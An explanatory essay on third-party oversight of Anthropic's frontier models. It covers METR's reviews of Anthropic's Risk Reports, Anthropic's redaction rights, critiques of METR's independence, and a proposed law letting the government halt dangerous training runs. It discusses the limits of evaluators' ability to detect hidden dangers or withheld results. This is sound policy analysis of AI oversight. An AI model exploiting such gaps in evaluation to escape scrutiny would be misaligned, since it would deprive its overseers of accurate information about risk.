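Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the October review "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's veto could still have affected the review even if Anthropic never used it, because reviewers may avoid criticism they expect the company to block. Nothing suggests this happened here, but readers couldn't tell if it had.

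Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for the November assessment and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could speed up other developers. The concern is legitimate, since publishing a better training method could make the race faster. It is also awkward, because the evidence that best shows how fast Anthropic is improving may often be what its rivals would most like to see.

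The redaction right in November covered more than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR had started the work in August, so older terms may have applied. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore knew some evidence was missing, but they had to trust METR's judgement about what it meant.

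A review can show that a company's argument is weak even if its conclusion is correct, as METR did in May 2026 with the staff survey in Anthropic's first Risk Report. It can also get a report corrected. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so it published an updated review alongside the original, which it recommended people read. But this was about three months after Anthropic released the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence and METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

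Reviewers can more easily find a problem than show that there is none. If they see only what the company gives them, they have to assume that it answered honestly and didn't withhold an alarming result. Embedded evaluators can check more for themselves by searching internal records and asking the engineers who ran a test. They still can't rule out a danger that neither they nor the company has thought to test for.

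SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standards of independence for accountants.

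METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. If METR reports that a model is dangerous, Anthropic can still release it and decline to renew METR's access.

Even legal authority isn't enough if nobody uses it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They had access, expertise and the power to intervene, all of which AI evaluators would also need, but they acted too slowly. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

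### A power to stop training

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would give the government some of this authority. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block training or a release it considered too dangerous. It would also include the waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

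The largest change from SB 53 is that, under Amodei's proposal, the government could stop a dangerous training run even if the company's own policy allowed it. Under SB 53, California can fine a company after it breaks a rule that the company wrote. The power to block would also apply to rivals, which addresses Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone, at least within the United States. A government could misjudge a model or use the power against a company it dislikes, so it would matter a lot who makes the decision and on what evidence.

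Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. A safety law can have this effect even if its supporters are sincere, because a large company can afford requirements that would ruin a small one.

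The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. An evaluation programme that costs $200 million a year, roughly Anthropic's share of its arrangement with Accenture, would take 40% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million a year. But a waiting period mostly slows the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and gives the others time to catch up. Congress could reduce the advantage for large companies by paying evaluators from a pooled fund, to which companies would contribute in proportion to their revenue. If the fund also chose the evaluators, no company could pick its own.
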